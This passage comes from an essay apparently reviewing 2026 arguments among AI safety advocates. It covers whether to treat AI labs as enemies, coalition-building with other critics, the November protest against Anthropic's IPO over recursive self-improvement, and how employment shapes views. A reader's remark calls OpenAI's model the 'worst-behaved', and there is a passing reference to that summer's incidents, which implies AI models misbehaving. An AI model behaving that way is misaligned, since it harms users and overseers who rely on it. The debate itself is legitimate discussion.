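Alfour applied the idea to AI in the discussion that followed. He said advocates had supported DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic when they should have expected a company racing to build AGI to use all its research for that purpose, including what it called safety research. His example was Paul Christiano's work at OpenAI on training models with human feedback, which later helped make ChatGPT possible. A critic answered that advocates could be harsher on OpenAI without being less careful, and that strict standards of evidence make criticism more effective. The dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements supports the critic, since the company gave way within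 days of a reporter publishing the documents.

*Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, a 2026 post, presented the opposite case, describing a causal chain from talk of enmity to conflict to catastrophe. In its account, people who expect the other side to try to destroy them stop looking for arrangements that would benefit both, and are more likely to strike first. The danger depends on the audience, so telling an unconnected colleague that two leaders hate each other does little harm, while telling one of those leaders on social media does a lot. The post's main example was a message in which Eliezer Yudkowsky warned Pete Hegseth that AI executives would "discard you like used toilet paper" if they could.

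Several readers replied that enmity is often one-sided. They argued that warning the public may start a fight, but if a company already treats the public as an obstacle, staying quiet leaves the public undefended. Another pointed out that some plans for AI governance assume the companies' leaders can work together, so people need to know how badly Altman and Dario Amodei get on. Others worried that AI researchers are unlikely to be persuaded by someone who calls them evil.

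Neither side had much evidence about AI. The year's events fit Alfour's version slightly better, because the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed slower development in September despite their quarrels. But that summer's incidents had given them a new reason to agree.

### Whether to join forces with other critics

Critch had wanted advocates to treat bias, unfairness and unemployment as part of the same problem as extinction, because a society that is falling apart cannot cooperate to control AI. By 2026 the argument was more about numbers. Transformer reported that 17 AI safety experts surveyed two years earlier had complained most about overly theoretical arguments and insularity in their own field. One of them, Daniel Filan of METR, returned to the oil comparison, saying that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think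 that something was going wrong".

Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing support for the group Humans First, argued that Congress would eventually pass AI legislation and that the organised groups that took part would shape it. The podcaster John Sherman also wanted to recruit people worried about their children or about data centres, although his main concern was extinction. A 2025 poll had found that extinction came last among the public's worries about AI in every demographic group, which makes extinction a poor basis for a mass movement.

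The commentator Anton Leicht feared that a movement about everything, an "omnicause", would drop the issue of extinction risk as soon as it had to compromise. He thought advocates' main assets were the credibility of experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could damage both.

Both sides can cite recent votes. Lawmakers worried about children and artists helped defeat the 2025 attempt to block state AI laws, which also preserved the states' power to regulate catastrophic risks. But when California finally passed a law on those risks, it followed an expert group's report. Broad coalitions have so far been better at stopping the industry's bills than at writing their own safety rules.

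### Turning on Anthropic

Advocates had found Anthropic the easiest AI company to defend, but in November 2026 many of them turned against it. On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced the MisAnthropic Statement, which accused Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement (RSI) while racing to achieve it first. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people signed, including Nobel laureates. Amodei had signed the center's 2023 statement on extinction. The center is not wholly neutral, since its director has advised Anthropic's competitor xAI.

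Raymond Arnold, who helps run the forum LessWrong and posts there as Raemon, decided to join the next day's protest. In *Attending the Anthropic IPO protest for banning RSI tomorrow (Nov 19)*, he wrote that he had tried for years to engage with the company on its merits and still thought Amodei had real convictions. He understood its plan, partly from talking to employees, as racing to build the most capable AI that people could still align safely, then using it to improve the world's position. He could imagine this working, but he thought Anthropic underestimated how hard alignment was and overestimated its own ability to stop at the right point. He argued that founders are usually too optimistic about their plans, and that although a failed start-up normally does little harm, Anthropic's failure might do more.

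Arnold wanted employees to spend their time arguing with their leaders, or asking politicians for laws that would stop Anthropic and everyone else. He conceded that the case for doing so immediately was not entirely obvious. A reader asked how he could convince anyone without evidence that Claude itself was misaligned, when the worst-behaved model was OpenAI's.

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), CA23 described much the same plan but objected on practical grounds that Anthropic would probably have less than a month's lead to use for alignment research. CA23 also thought Anthropic had probably improved some competitors' safety practices. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Soares criticized the company on its own premises, arguing that anyone who builds superintelligence because others will do it anyway has an even greater duty to change those circumstances.

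In *The pro-Anthropic protest*, Tadepalli (2026) argued that the demonstrators had been far too gentle. Some carried signs with jokes that only insiders would understand, and one sign reproached the company with "You said you wouldn't push the frontier". A speaker shouted "shut it down!", then returned to the microphone to explain that this meant only recursive self-improvement. Tadepalli thought reporters would take the protest for a family squabble. He had helped organise a strike of graduate students at the University of California in 2022. Most of those students liked their own supervisors, but nobody softened the message to spare them, and the professors he spoke to understood.

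That is useful evidence that people can forgive a protest against their institution. The comparison is imperfect because the students wanted better terms from the university and did not ask professors to give up their research, while Anthropic's employees would have to stop doing the work they were hired for. Amodei had also told staff to stop listening to outside activists, according to a New York Times article that Tadepalli quotes.

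### Experience, employers and temperament

Tadepalli, unusually, had tried his own advice. The 2023 post drew on a real defeat, and Nanda knew his company's rules firsthand. Alexander and Critch reasoned mainly from incentives, as did those who argued against treating the companies as enemies. Arnold based his view of Anthropic on long acquaintance, but his central claim was a forecast about whether its plan would work.

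Where people worked explains some of the disagreement. Ngo and Nanda urged restraint while working at AI companies, and Soares and Arnold pressed harder from outside. But Critch was outside when he defended OpenAI, and the Anthropic employee who favoured a moratorium was building more capable models. People who believe in working from inside are also more likely to take jobs at the companies. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind who had once agreed with Nanda came round to Soares's view. They remembered being afraid to speak publicly while at OpenAI, even when they did not much mind whether they kept the job.

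Ngo wrote in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that he and the activists disagreed much more about "vibes and culture" than about substance, since he also wanted AI development to go more slowly.

The remaining disagreement is about how hard alignment is. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that a company can be the best available and still inadequate. If safety mainly requires competence and care, Anthropic could probably supply them, and advocates have good reason to help it. If the problem is much harder than that, he thought things looked grim whichever company was ahead.
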